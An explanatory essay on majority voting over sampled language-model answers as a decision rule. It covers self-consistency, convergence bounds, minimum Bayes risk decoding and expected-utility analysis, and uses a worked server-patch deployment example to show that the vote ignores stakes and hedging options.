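# Majority voting over sampled language-model answers as a decision rule

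## What does a program do when it takes a majority vote over a model's answers?

To take a majority vote over a language model's answers, a program sends the model the same question several times, counts the answers and keeps the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to raise scores on arithmetic and commonsense problems. Programs now also use the vote to choose what to do next. The vote is then a decision rule, which is a fixed procedure that takes the available information and returns a choice. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, has its own standards for such rules, and a rule can do well on a benchmark without meeting them.

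Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. Before installing a software patch, it asks a language model whether the patch is sound, repeating the same prompt 40 times. The model answers yes 26 times and no 14 times, so the agent takes yes as the result.

### How one prompt yields different answers

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, give the standard form. If token $i$ has score $\ell_i$, its probability is

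$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. Take two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At $T=1$ the first comes up 73% of the time, and at $T=0.5$ it comes up 88% of the time. As $T$ approaches 0 the higher score always wins, which is greedy decoding. At ordinary temperatures one early draw can send a chain of reasoning down a different route, so two runs of the same prompt may end in different answers. Each complete answer that comes out of this process is a sample.

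A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, which should make it repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to server load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. The caller may not be able to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list it among the settings that can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and a user post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default of 1. With such models, the provider's settings determine how much the answers in the vote vary.

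### How the program counts

A sample usually contains a page of reasoning with the answer near the end, so the program first has to extract an answer it can compare with the others. For arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". Some samples yield no usable answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, dropped these before voting; they made up about 0.5% of one model's samples and 1.4% of another's.

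Write $a_1, \dots, a_N$ for the extracted answers. The program returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracket equals 1 when sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$, and the formula picks the answer with the most votes. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives the vote share, which is 26/40, or 0.65, for "yes" in the patch case. The accurate name for the rule is "plurality vote", although "majority vote" is the common one. As Hariri and colleagues point out, a strict majority needs more than half the votes, while this rule will return an answer with far fewer if the rest are split among other answers.

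The formula does not include the reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the step as "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths, which means adding up all the paths that lead to the same answer, regardless of the reasoning in each. They also note that the method needs answers from a fixed set, since the program must be able to tell whether two answers are the same.

### The 2022 result and present use

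Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes a plurality vote over their final answers. The idea is that a hard problem has many routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first stretch and gave 40. One sampled chain subtracted both stretches from 60, another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, and both arrived at 25.

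The experiment compared this vote with greedy decoding on the same prompts, which contained eight worked examples for most of the arithmetic tasks. The researchers drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over 10 runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Counting all samples equally did no worse than weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that sample, adjusted for length, which scored 74.1%.

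That model dates from 2022, and the gains on strong models have since shrunk. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, still counts voting among the most widely used ways of using extra computation to answer a question. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight added 3.5 percentage points for models that answer without extended reasoning and 1.1 points for reasoning models. The reasoning models had less to gain because they started at about 95% or higher, and both groups closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, none beat the unweighted count after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

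A majority vote can change little when a model nearly always repeats its answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of the questions in an official law-school admission test. When they got a question wrong, they usually got it wrong all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none wrong. For a small model, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong. Newer methods are still compared with majority voting. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) takes the vote's answer as the default and counts how many errors each newer method fixes and introduces.

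### What the count converges to

For a given prompt, the model has some probability $p_k$ of giving each possible answer $k$, and the most probable answer is the mode. As the program draws more samples, each answer's vote share approaches its probability, so the winning answer converges to the mode. In *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) therefore treat the vote as an estimate of the mode, a problem already studied in statistics and voting theory.

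The mode may or may not be the right answer, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove a bound for each case. Let answer 1 be the right one, among $K$ possible answers, and let the $N$ samples be independent. If $p_1$ is larger than every other $p_k$, then

$$\Pr(\text{vote picks the right answer}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

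If instead some wrong answer $k$ has $p_k > p_1$, then

$$\Pr(\text{vote picks the right answer}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

The first bound goes to 1 as $N$ grows and the second goes to 0, both exponentially fast.

The proof is short. Take two answers $a$ and $b$ with $p_a > p_b$, and score each sample $+1$ if it gives $a$, $-1$ if it gives $b$ and 0 otherwise. Answer $b$ draws level with $a$ or passes it exactly when the total score is zero or less. Markov's inequality, a standard cap on how often a non-negative quantity can be large, limits the probability of that event to

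$$\left(p_a e^{-t} + p_b e^{t} + 1 - p_a - p_b\right)^N$$

for any positive $t$. The choice $e^t = \sqrt{p_a/p_b}$ makes this as small as possible, and the expression becomes $(1 - (\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{p_b})^2)^N$, which is at most $e^{-N(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{p_b})^2}$. Adding up this risk over every rival of the right answer gives the first bound. For the second, the same inequality applies with the wrong answer in the lead.

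*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose errors are scattered. If there are seven wrong answers at 10% each, the first bound puts the chance that a vote over 100 samples is right at 96.7% or more, compared with 30% for a single sample. If a wrong answer instead has the 30% and the right answer has 10%, a single sample is right 10% of the time and the vote over 100 samples is right less than 0.5% of the time. The guide also lists as a property of the method that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples, but the second bound rules that out as a general claim.

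Feng and colleagues call a question "aligned" if the right answer is the model's most probable answer (its mode), and "misaligned" otherwise. These terms are unrelated to alignment in AI safety. They prove a similar bound in which the speed of convergence depends on $(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now the two highest answer probabilities. In four pairings of model and benchmark, this margin had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the measured speed. Their own method, Blend-ASC, decides during the run which questions need more samples, and it used 6.8 times fewer samples on average than taking a fixed number per question. It reaches the same mode with fewer samples, so it still settles on a wrong answer when a question is misaligned.

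Misaligned questions are very common for small models on hard material. Bahuguna drew 64 samples on each of 198 graduate-level science questions and found that, compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. These figures need some care, since they count any loss, however small, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Still, voting can raise average accuracy while doing harm on most questions, so a higher average doesn't show that voting will help a program decide about one particular patch.

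The patch case has only two answers. If the model's true probability of saying yes is 0.65, the bound allows at most a 16% chance that yes doesn't win a majority of 40 samples. The exact binomial probability is 3.6%, so the bound is loose at this sample size. More calls would lower that probability, but they would only establish which answer the model tends to give, not whether the patch is sound, since samples from one model can all share a mistake.

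### The vote as a decision rule

Decision theory describes a choice with a few terms. A state is a way the world may be: here the patch is sound or it is faulty. An action is something the system can do about it, such as installing the patch or holding it back. A utility function $u(a, s)$ gives a number for how good the outcome is when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up:

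$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(a, s)$$

Decision rules include taking the action with the highest expected utility, always installing, and installing whenever "yes" gets the most votes.

Unlike the expected-utility formula, the vote has no $u$, so it doesn't account for how bad a faulty patch or a delay would be. It also uses the counts only to find the largest, so a result of 21 to 19 leads to the same action as 40 to 0. These gaps are easy to miss on benchmarks. Hariri and colleagues note that the utility in reasoning benchmarks is often exact correctness, and when only the exactly right answer scores, the most probable answer is the best one to give.

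The 40 samples are answers to a question about the state, so the program also needs a line of code that acts on the result by starting the installation if it is "yes". The prompt could instead ask the model directly whether to install. Each sample would then be a proposed action, but the counting code would be the same.

The code that takes the vote belongs to the scaffold, the ordinary program that calls a model, combines its outputs and acts on them. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, describes workflows in which a script holds the loop, the branching and the intermediate results, and the model's context holds only the final answer. One workflow that comes with the tool researches a question on the web and, according to *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, takes a vote on each claim before it reports. noze's *Tutorial*, from a company blog, describes this step as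 a majority vote among independent agents that each try to refute the claim. The tally of their judgments determines whether the claim is kept or dropped.

A system that votes over a model's answers can follow a rule that no single sample follows. If the model says yes to installing a patch with probability 0.65, an agent that calls it once and obeys will install the patch 65% of the time. An agent that calls it 40 times with the same prompt and takes the majority vote will install it about 96% of the time. If the script instead requires 30 yes votes, an agent that gets 26 will hold the patch back. Reading all 40 samples would not reveal that threshold, because it is set in the script. Conversely, every sample might carefully weigh the cost of a bad patch, but the program would count only its yes or no.

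## For what goal is the most frequent answer the best choice?

Majority voting chooses the answer with the highest expected utility when the goal is to be exactly right as often as possible, even though its formula contains no utility function. Zero-one utility represents this goal by assigning 1 to the exactly right answer and 0 to every other, so a near miss gets no credit and all mistakes are equally bad.

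### From zero-one utility to the mode

Let the state $s$ be the right answer to a question, which the program doesn't know, and let the action $a$ be the answer it gives. Zero-one utility is then $u(a,s) = \mathbf{1}[a=s]$, and the expected utility of answering $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\mathbf{1}[a=s] = P(s=a)$$

The sum runs over every answer $s$ that might be right. The indicator is 0 unless $s = a$, so the sum equals the probability that $a$ is right. The best answer to give is therefore the one most likely to be right. If the model gives each answer with the same probability that the answer is right, the best answer is the model's mode, and the vote converges to it as the number of samples grows.

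Suppose that in the bike-trip problem 25 miles has probability 0.5, 40 miles has 0.3 and 45 miles has 0.2. These probabilities are also the expected utilities of the three answers, so 25 is the best one to give. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove the same result in terms of loss. The lowest expected loss any answer can reach is $1-\max_k p_k$, the probability that the best answer is wrong, which is 0.5 here.

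The same answer is best if the values 1 and 0 are replaced by any value $r$ for a right answer and any lower value $w$ for every wrong one. Expected utility is then $EU(a) = w + (r-w)P(s=a)$, which still rises with the probability of being right. A heavy penalty applied equally to all mistakes therefore doesn't change which answer is best, though it could make giving no answer better still, if the program is allowed to do that.

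The program has no access to $P(s)$, so it uses vote shares as if they were probabilities of being right. This assumes that the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one, and drawing more samples doesn't make that assumption any more accurate. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, observe that few earlier studies of a closely related method had considered this assumption.

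The derivation also requires each sample to report a state, so that a state's vote share can stand in for its probability, $P(s)$. If the samples propose actions instead, the vote share of "install" estimates how often the model proposes installing, which is not a term in the formula. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, use a rule that weighs each possible output against a separate set of states. They note that picking the most probable state is right when the goal is classification accuracy.

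All errors must also be equally bad. In the patch case, installing a faulty patch would have to be as bad as holding back a sound one, which is seldom true. With numerical answers, being off by one would have to be as bad as being off by a thousand.

### Voting as minimum Bayes risk decoding

Researchers in machine translation found the limits of zero-one utility early. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so a system spreads its probability over a huge number of outputs. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from translation systems. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. Earlier work had found that the most probable translation was often the empty string. Counting identical outputs helps little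 when almost every output is different, and the most probable translation can be worthless even if the model generally translates well.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding deals with this by giving partial credit. It chooses the output with the highest average utility against the samples:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u(a, a_i)$$

Here $u(a, a_i)$ is how good output $a$ would be if sample $a_i$ were the right answer. For translations, it could measure how many words or phrases two sentences share. Each sample is used both as a candidate for the final output and as a guess at the right output. A translation that resembles many other samples gets a high score even if no other sample matches it word for word.

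If the utility is exact match, $u(a, a_i)$ is 1 when the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, and the sum counts votes. In the patch case, "yes" scores 26/40 and "no" scores 14/40, so the method returns "yes", as the vote did. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) concludes that self-consistency is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, with exact match on the final answer as the utility. Hariri and colleagues state the same equivalence. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, whose "consensus" scores are also votes by exact match.

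The equivalence explains why voting in the original self-consistency experiments worked better over random samples than over the outputs of beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs. Bertsch and colleagues point out that the average in the formula is meant to estimate an expected utility. The estimate is unbiased when it uses random samples, but not when it uses a list of the model's most likely outputs.

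They recommend using the system's evaluation measure as the utility, but the method then inherits that measure's faults. They cite a translation study in which human readers preferred a different setting from the one with the best automatic score.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, bound how much utility the method can lose compared with the best possible output. They measure utility against the answers that people would give. For utilities that a program can compute by multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers, with $d \ge 4$, the loss after $n$ samples is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

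$$2W + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n}$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. More samples shrink the other two terms but not $2W$. Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore still relies on the model's probabilities, although it drops the assumption that all errors are equally bad.

### Mean, median and mode

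A small example shows how much depends on the utility. Suppose an agent asks a model how many minutes a server will be down during an update, and ten samples come back:

$$10,\ 10,\ 10,\ 10,\ 20,\ 20,\ 30,\ 30,\ 40,\ 70$$

The mode is 10, with four votes, the median is 20, and the mean is 250/10 = 25. If each sample has a 1-in-10 chance of being right, the three answers compare as follows.

| Answer given | Chance of being exactly right | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
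|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (mode) | 0.4 | 15 | 550 |
| 20 (median) | 0.2 | 13 | 350 |
| 25 (mean) | 0 | 14 | 325 |

Each answer is the best choice in exactly one column. For the answer 20, the absolute error is 10 minutes for each of the four samples at 10, 0 for the two at 20, 10 for each of the two at 30, and 20 and 50 for the remaining two. The errors total 130 minutes, an average of 13 minutes per sample.

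The median minimises total absolute error because at most half the samples lie on either side of it. Moving the answer from 20 to 21 adds a minute of error for each of the six samples at or below 20 and removes a minute for each of the four above, so the total grows by two minutes. Moving it to 19 also adds two minutes, because the error grows for the six samples at or above 20 and shrinks for the four at 10.

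For squared error, *REAL* (2026) gives a short proof. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $y$, the unknown right value. The expected squared error of any answer $v$ splits into two parts:

$$E[(v-y)^2] = (v-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The variance doesn't depend on the answer, so the best choice is $v = \mu$. In the example the variance is 325, and answering 10 adds $(10-25)^2 = 225$, which gives the 550 in the table.

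*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) turned these facts into a procedure that samples several numbers from the model, then applies the rule suited to the error measure. *TRACT* (2025) credits Lukasik and colleagues with the underlying observation that ordinary decoding implicitly minimises zero-one error and is therefore a poor fit for numerical scores.

The best answer under squared error here is 25, but no sample gave it, and a plurality vote can only return an answer that some sample gave. Exact match is sometimes the right utility for a number, though. If the agent had asked which line of code contains a bug, an answer between two candidate lines would be useless, and the mode would be the right choice.

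### Experiments with other utilities

Researchers have tested the choice between mean and mode on language models that act as judges by scoring other models' answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that the mode discards the probabilities a judge assigns to less likely scores. Suppose a judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.51 and a 5 with probability 0.49, and another response a 4 with probability 0.51 and a 1 with probability 0.49. Both have a mode of 4, but their means are 4.49 and 2.53.

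Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode of the scores from four judge models. They read the probability of every possible score directly from the model, so their mode is the score that a vote would converge to. They tested whether the judge favoured the response that people had preferred, and the mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

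The gap between the mode and the mean was large when the judge scored each response separately, without reasoning first. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, Llama-3.1-8B reached 72.2% with the mode, 73.6% with the median and 79.3% with the mean. For GPT-4o the figures were 84.0%, 84.6% and 88.0%. Much of the difference comes from ties, which earned half a point. The mode gave both responses the same score in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and on those pairs the mean picked the preferred response 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. When the judges reasoned before scoring, their probabilities were concentrated around one score, so the mean was close to the mode. These results are only indirect evidence for the theory, because the models are older and the test measures how often the judge picks the better response rather than its squared error.

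Tomov and colleagues ran a closer test, on questions with several right answers. Their utility penalises every item that an answer wrongly includes or leaves out. Under this penalty, the best answer contains each item with a probability of at least one half, and it can differ from the most frequent answer. Suppose five samples list the services that a patch will restart: two list A alone, one lists A and B, one lists B and C, and one lists A, B and C. "A alone" wins the vote. But A appears in four samples, B in three and C in two, so the item-by-item rule returns A and B. Measured against the five samples, that answer averages 1.0 errors and "A alone" averages 1.2.

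The experiment used 20 samples per question from four open Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. The item-by-item rule made 6% to 15% fewer errors than a vote over whole sets. On F1, a different measure of overlap that the rule was not built to maximise, the gains were only 0.004 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule improved most on other methods where the samples disagreed most. On TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer and only an exact match counts, the most frequent answer is the best choice in theory, and the two rules gave the same results.

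Instead of counting answers, Daheim and Gurevych had models write 64 candidate reviews of a research paper, estimated the probability of each score that a human reviewer might give the paper, and chose the review with the highest expected utility over those scores. A separate model rated the results from 1 to 4 on how easily an author could act on them. On one set of conference papers, the average rating rose from 1.99 for a random sample to 2.13 with Gemma 3, and from 1.92 to 2.26 with Mistral 3, even though the model that predicted the scores was right only 32.6% of the time in validation. In a tutoring task, expected utility raised the reward from 0.858 to 0.892, while a rule that guards against the worst case lowered it to 0.809. The comparison is with a single random sample because a vote needs matching answers, and two full-length reviews would hardly ever be the same.

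### Samples as noisy readings of one ranking

A different argument for the vote applies when the prompt asks what to do. It starts from random utility models, which economists use to explain why the same person chooses differently on different occasions. The chooser has one stable utility $V_i$ for each option $i$, but each time reads it with some random noise $\varepsilon_i$:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

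The chooser then takes the option with the highest reading. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes a common version in which $V_i$ is the option's expected utility. When the chooser is a language model, each sample is one noisy choice. If the model chooses better options more often, its most frequent choice has the highest expected utility, and the program can find it without access to any probabilities or utilities. But the model's utilities may differ from those of the person running the program.

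If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, one option has a higher utility than another exactly when the chooser picks it more often. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) traces this result to Manski's 1975 work, and *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) proves a version of it for a broad class of noise distributions.

The better of two options cannot come up less often than the worse one. Suppose A has a higher utility than B, and consider any set of noise values for which B wins. If A and B swap noise values, A wins, because it now has the noise that made B win plus a higher utility. The swapped values are just as likely as the original ones because the noise has the same distribution for both options, so every case in which B wins is matched by an equally likely case in which A wins.

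Other kinds of error are also harmless. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) describes an agent that picks the best of $J$ options with a probability above $1/J$ and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. With four options and a 30% chance of picking the best, each of the others is picked about 23% of the time, so the best still wins a vote over many picks. Another agent in the paper makes a random shortlist that always includes the best option, then picks from it at random. Again with four options, and a shortlist of two, the best is picked 50% of the time and each of the others about 17%.

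Unequal noise is a different matter, and *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) defines the models so that each option may have its own noise distribution. Take three options with these utilities, where each reading is too high or too low with equal chance:

| Option | True utility | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 or 11 |
| B | 8 | 3 or 13 |
| C | 7 | 2 or 12 |

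B wins when it reads 13, which is half the time. C wins when it reads 12 and B reads 3, which is a quarter of the time. A wins the remaining quarter, when both B and C read low. The vote converges to B, with 50% of the votes, although A is the best option. Without C, A and B would tie at 50% each, so C, the worst option, takes all its votes from A.

With two options, symmetric noise can at most bring the worse option to a tie, but lopsided noise can make it win. Suppose A has a utility of 10, which every sample estimates correctly, and B has a utility of 8, which samples estimate as 11 with probability 0.8 and as −4 with probability 0.2. The estimates for B average $0.8 \times 11 - 0.2 \times 4 = 8$, its true utility, yet B gets 80% of the votes. This could happen with a risky patch if four samples in five leave out the way it might fail and the fifth overweights that failure.

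The condition also fails if the best option never comes up in some samples. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* studies this problem in people's choices of insurance deductibles, and finds that no model with Manski's property could explain how often they chose the $200 deductible. Suppose a language model's best plan comes up in only 30% of the samples and wins whenever it does. A second-best plan that comes up in every sample will then get 70% of the vote.

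Whether language models have anything like a single ranking can be tested. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or two numbers of animals saved. For each model in each of four subject areas, they fitted one utility ranking to most of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, ranging from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 fits. Choices between policies were the hardest to predict, averaging 92.1%.

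This is good evidence that one ranking can summarise a model's pairwise choices. It is weaker evidence about voting, because the researchers ran the models at temperature 0 and varied only the order of the two options. They didn't measure how a model's choices vary over repeated samples, so we can't tell from the study whether the noise is equal across options.

The rankings also did not carry over to other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that if their text won a writing competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred text written for a high-ranked outcome over text written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. Telling the models to try hard, however, improved the writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. A ranking fitted to direct questions about outcomes may therefore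 not be the ranking that shapes a model's samples when a program prompts it for its next action.

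## What is lost when the vote ignores how much is at stake?

Few practical decisions have zero-one utility. In the patch case, a sound patch brings a small improvement and a faulty one can take the servers down. There is also a middle course. The agent can deploy the patch, which here means installing it on every server at once. It can hold the patch back. Or it can start a staged rollout, installing the patch on a few servers and going no further if they fail. Suppose the company that owns the servers values the outcomes like this:

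| Action | Patch is sound | Patch is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 | −20 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Staged rollout | 0.8 | −1 |

The staged rollout earns slightly less than deploying when the patch is sound, because most servers get the fix late, but it does a twentieth of the damage when the patch is faulty.

The model said yes, the patch is sound, in 26 of 40 samples. Reading that vote share as a probability of 0.65 is generous to the vote, since the samples may share a mistake, but it gives us something to calculate with:

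$$EU(\text{deploy}) = 0.65 \times 1 + 0.35 \times (-20) = -6.35$$

$$EU(\text{hold}) = 0$$

$$EU(\text{staged rollout}) = 0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times (-1) = 0.17$$

Under majority vote the agent deploys, the worst of the three actions, whereas maximizing expected utility would lead it to choose the staged rollout. Over 100 patches like this one, deploying every time would gain 65 and lose 700, while staged rollouts would gain 52 and lose 35. An agent that always deploys would still be right about the patch 65 times in 100, and no fixed answer would be right more often, so the loss comes from ignoring the stakes rather than from poor accuracy.

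The vote leads to deployment on too little evidence, and it cannot produce the staged rollout. Fixing one of these faults would not fix the other.

### The wrong threshold

Leave the staged rollout aside for a moment and let $p$ be the probability that the patch is sound. Deploying beats holding when

$$p - 20(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{20}{21} \approx 0.952$$

Under majority voting, the decision is to deploy whenever more than half the samples are "yes". At $p = 0.9$, which would be a vote of 36 to 4, deploying still has an expected utility of −1.1.

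In general, if going ahead gains $g$ when things are fine and loses $l$ when they are not, the threshold for going ahead is $l/(g+l)$. This equals one half only when $g = l$. A program that deploys on a simple majority therefore implicitly treats the loss from a faulty patch as equal to the gain from a sound one.

Ignoring the stakes can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the patch closes a security hole that attackers are already using, so that deploying a sound patch has a utility of 100, while deploying a faulty one still has a utility of −20. The threshold for deploying falls to 20/120, or one in six. If only 14 of 40 sampled answers are "sound", deploying has an expected utility of $0.35 \times 100 - 0.65 \times 20 = 22$, but an agent that follows the majority vote doesn't deploy the patch.

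Philosophers have studied the same fault in work on moral uncertainty, where a person knows the facts but not which moral theory is right. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine someone deciding whether to seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly greater harm. This person has 51% credence in a view on which harming people is no worse than letting them be harmed, which mildly favours going ahead, and 49% credence in a view on which going ahead is gravely wrong. Following the more likely view means doing the harm, which MacAskill and Ord call morally reckless. They propose maximising expected choice-worthiness instead. Like expected utility, this is a probability-weighted average, but the probabilities are the person's credences in moral theories and the values are the strengths of the reasons each theory gives.

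### The missing hedge

Raising the threshold to 20/21 would stop the agent from deploying on 26 votes. The agent would hold the patch back and earn 0, although the staged rollout is worth 0.17. This shortfall grows as the evidence improves. At $p = 0.95$, just under the new threshold, the agent would still hold the patch back and forgo a staged rollout worth 0.71.

With all three actions available, the decision has two thresholds. The staged rollout beats holding when $0.8p - (1-p) > 0$, which gives $p > 5/9$. Deploying beats the staged rollout when its expected extra gain exceeds its expected extra loss, so $0.2p > 19(1-p)$, which gives $p > 95/96$.

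| Probability that the patch is sound | Best action | What the vote does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Hold | Hold |
| 0.5 to 0.556 | Hold | Deploy |
| 0.556 to 0.990 | Staged rollout | Deploy |
| Above 0.990 | Deploy | Deploy |

The staged rollout is a hedge, and its value comes entirely from not knowing whether the patch is sound. It is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities, but deploying earns more if the patch is sound, and holding loses less if it is faulty.

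Asking the model for an action instead of a verdict on the patch doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each sample first makes up its mind whether the patch is sound and then names the best action for that state. The 26 samples that believe in the patch will say "deploy" and the other 14 will say "hold". The staged rollout gets no votes at all, and it would get none from 4,000 samples either. Weighting the votes by confidence can't rescue it, and neither can asking a second model to pick the best of the 40 proposals, because it is not among them. (A sample that stayed undecided about the patch and weighed the costs itself could propose it.)

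The standard example of this structure comes from a 1991 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which Spelman (2017) quotes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she is certain it is not the best drug for him, because B and C each carry a 50% risk of killing him.

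Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, illustrates a version of the case with utilities of 100 for a complete cure, −100 for death and 75 for the safe treatment, drug A. Each risky drug then has an expected utility of 0. Suppose a language model is sampled 40 times and each sample names one drug as the cure, with 26 votes for B, 14 for C and, again, none for A. B wins, but if the vote shares are treated as probabilities, its expected utility is only $65 - 35 = 30$. B would need at least an 87.5% probability of being the cure to match the safe drug.

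Jackson meant his case as an objection to the view that people are obliged to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. The dispute depends on what "should" means. If a better-informed colleague later tells Jill that B was the cure, she may well say that she should have prescribed B. Some philosophers conclude that "should" has two senses, one relative to the facts and one relative to the evidence. Spelman accepts that Jill could say this but points out that she would not say she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing A. Peter Graham, who thinks that obligations do depend on the facts, grants that Jill should prescribe A but takes this "should" to be pragmatic, not moral. The pragmatic "should" is enough for a program, because it has to choose before anyone knows which state it is in.

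Hindsight does cause trouble when people test such programs, though. Suppose the company checks its agent against old patches and marks a decision correct only if no other action would have turned out better. Like the vote, this test favors the action most likely to turn out best, regardless of how much is at stake. The staged rollout would score zero on every patch, so an agent tuned to do well on the test would learn never to use it.

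MacAskill and Ord apply the argument to moral uncertainty with a case about a scarce drug. Susan, a doctor, can give all of it to Anne, a human patient, who would reach a welfare of 50, or to Charlotte, a chimpanzee, who would reach 100. She can also split it, which would leave each of them at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

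| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | It counts fully | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, yet it is plainly what she ought to do. MacAskill and Ord conclude that any rule is mistaken if it always picks an option that is best according to some theory the person finds credible. This rules out My Favourite Option, which chooses the option most likely to be permissible. The argument applies equally to a vote over samples that each reason as if one state were certain, because the winner is always the best action for some state.

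### Multiplying a payoff by a thousand

Suppose the company discovers that a faulty patch would also destroy its backups, and it changes the −20 in the table to −20,000. If the agent still asks only whether the patch is sound, the count is still 26 to 14 and the agent still deploys. But the expected utility of deploying is now −6,999.35, and the probability needed for deploying to beat holding has risen from 95.2% to 99.995%.

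If we restore the −20 and instead multiply the gain from deploying a sound patch by a thousand, the expected utility of deploying becomes $650 - 7 = 643$, easily the best of the actions. The vote now selects the right action, but by luck, because it works the same way as before.

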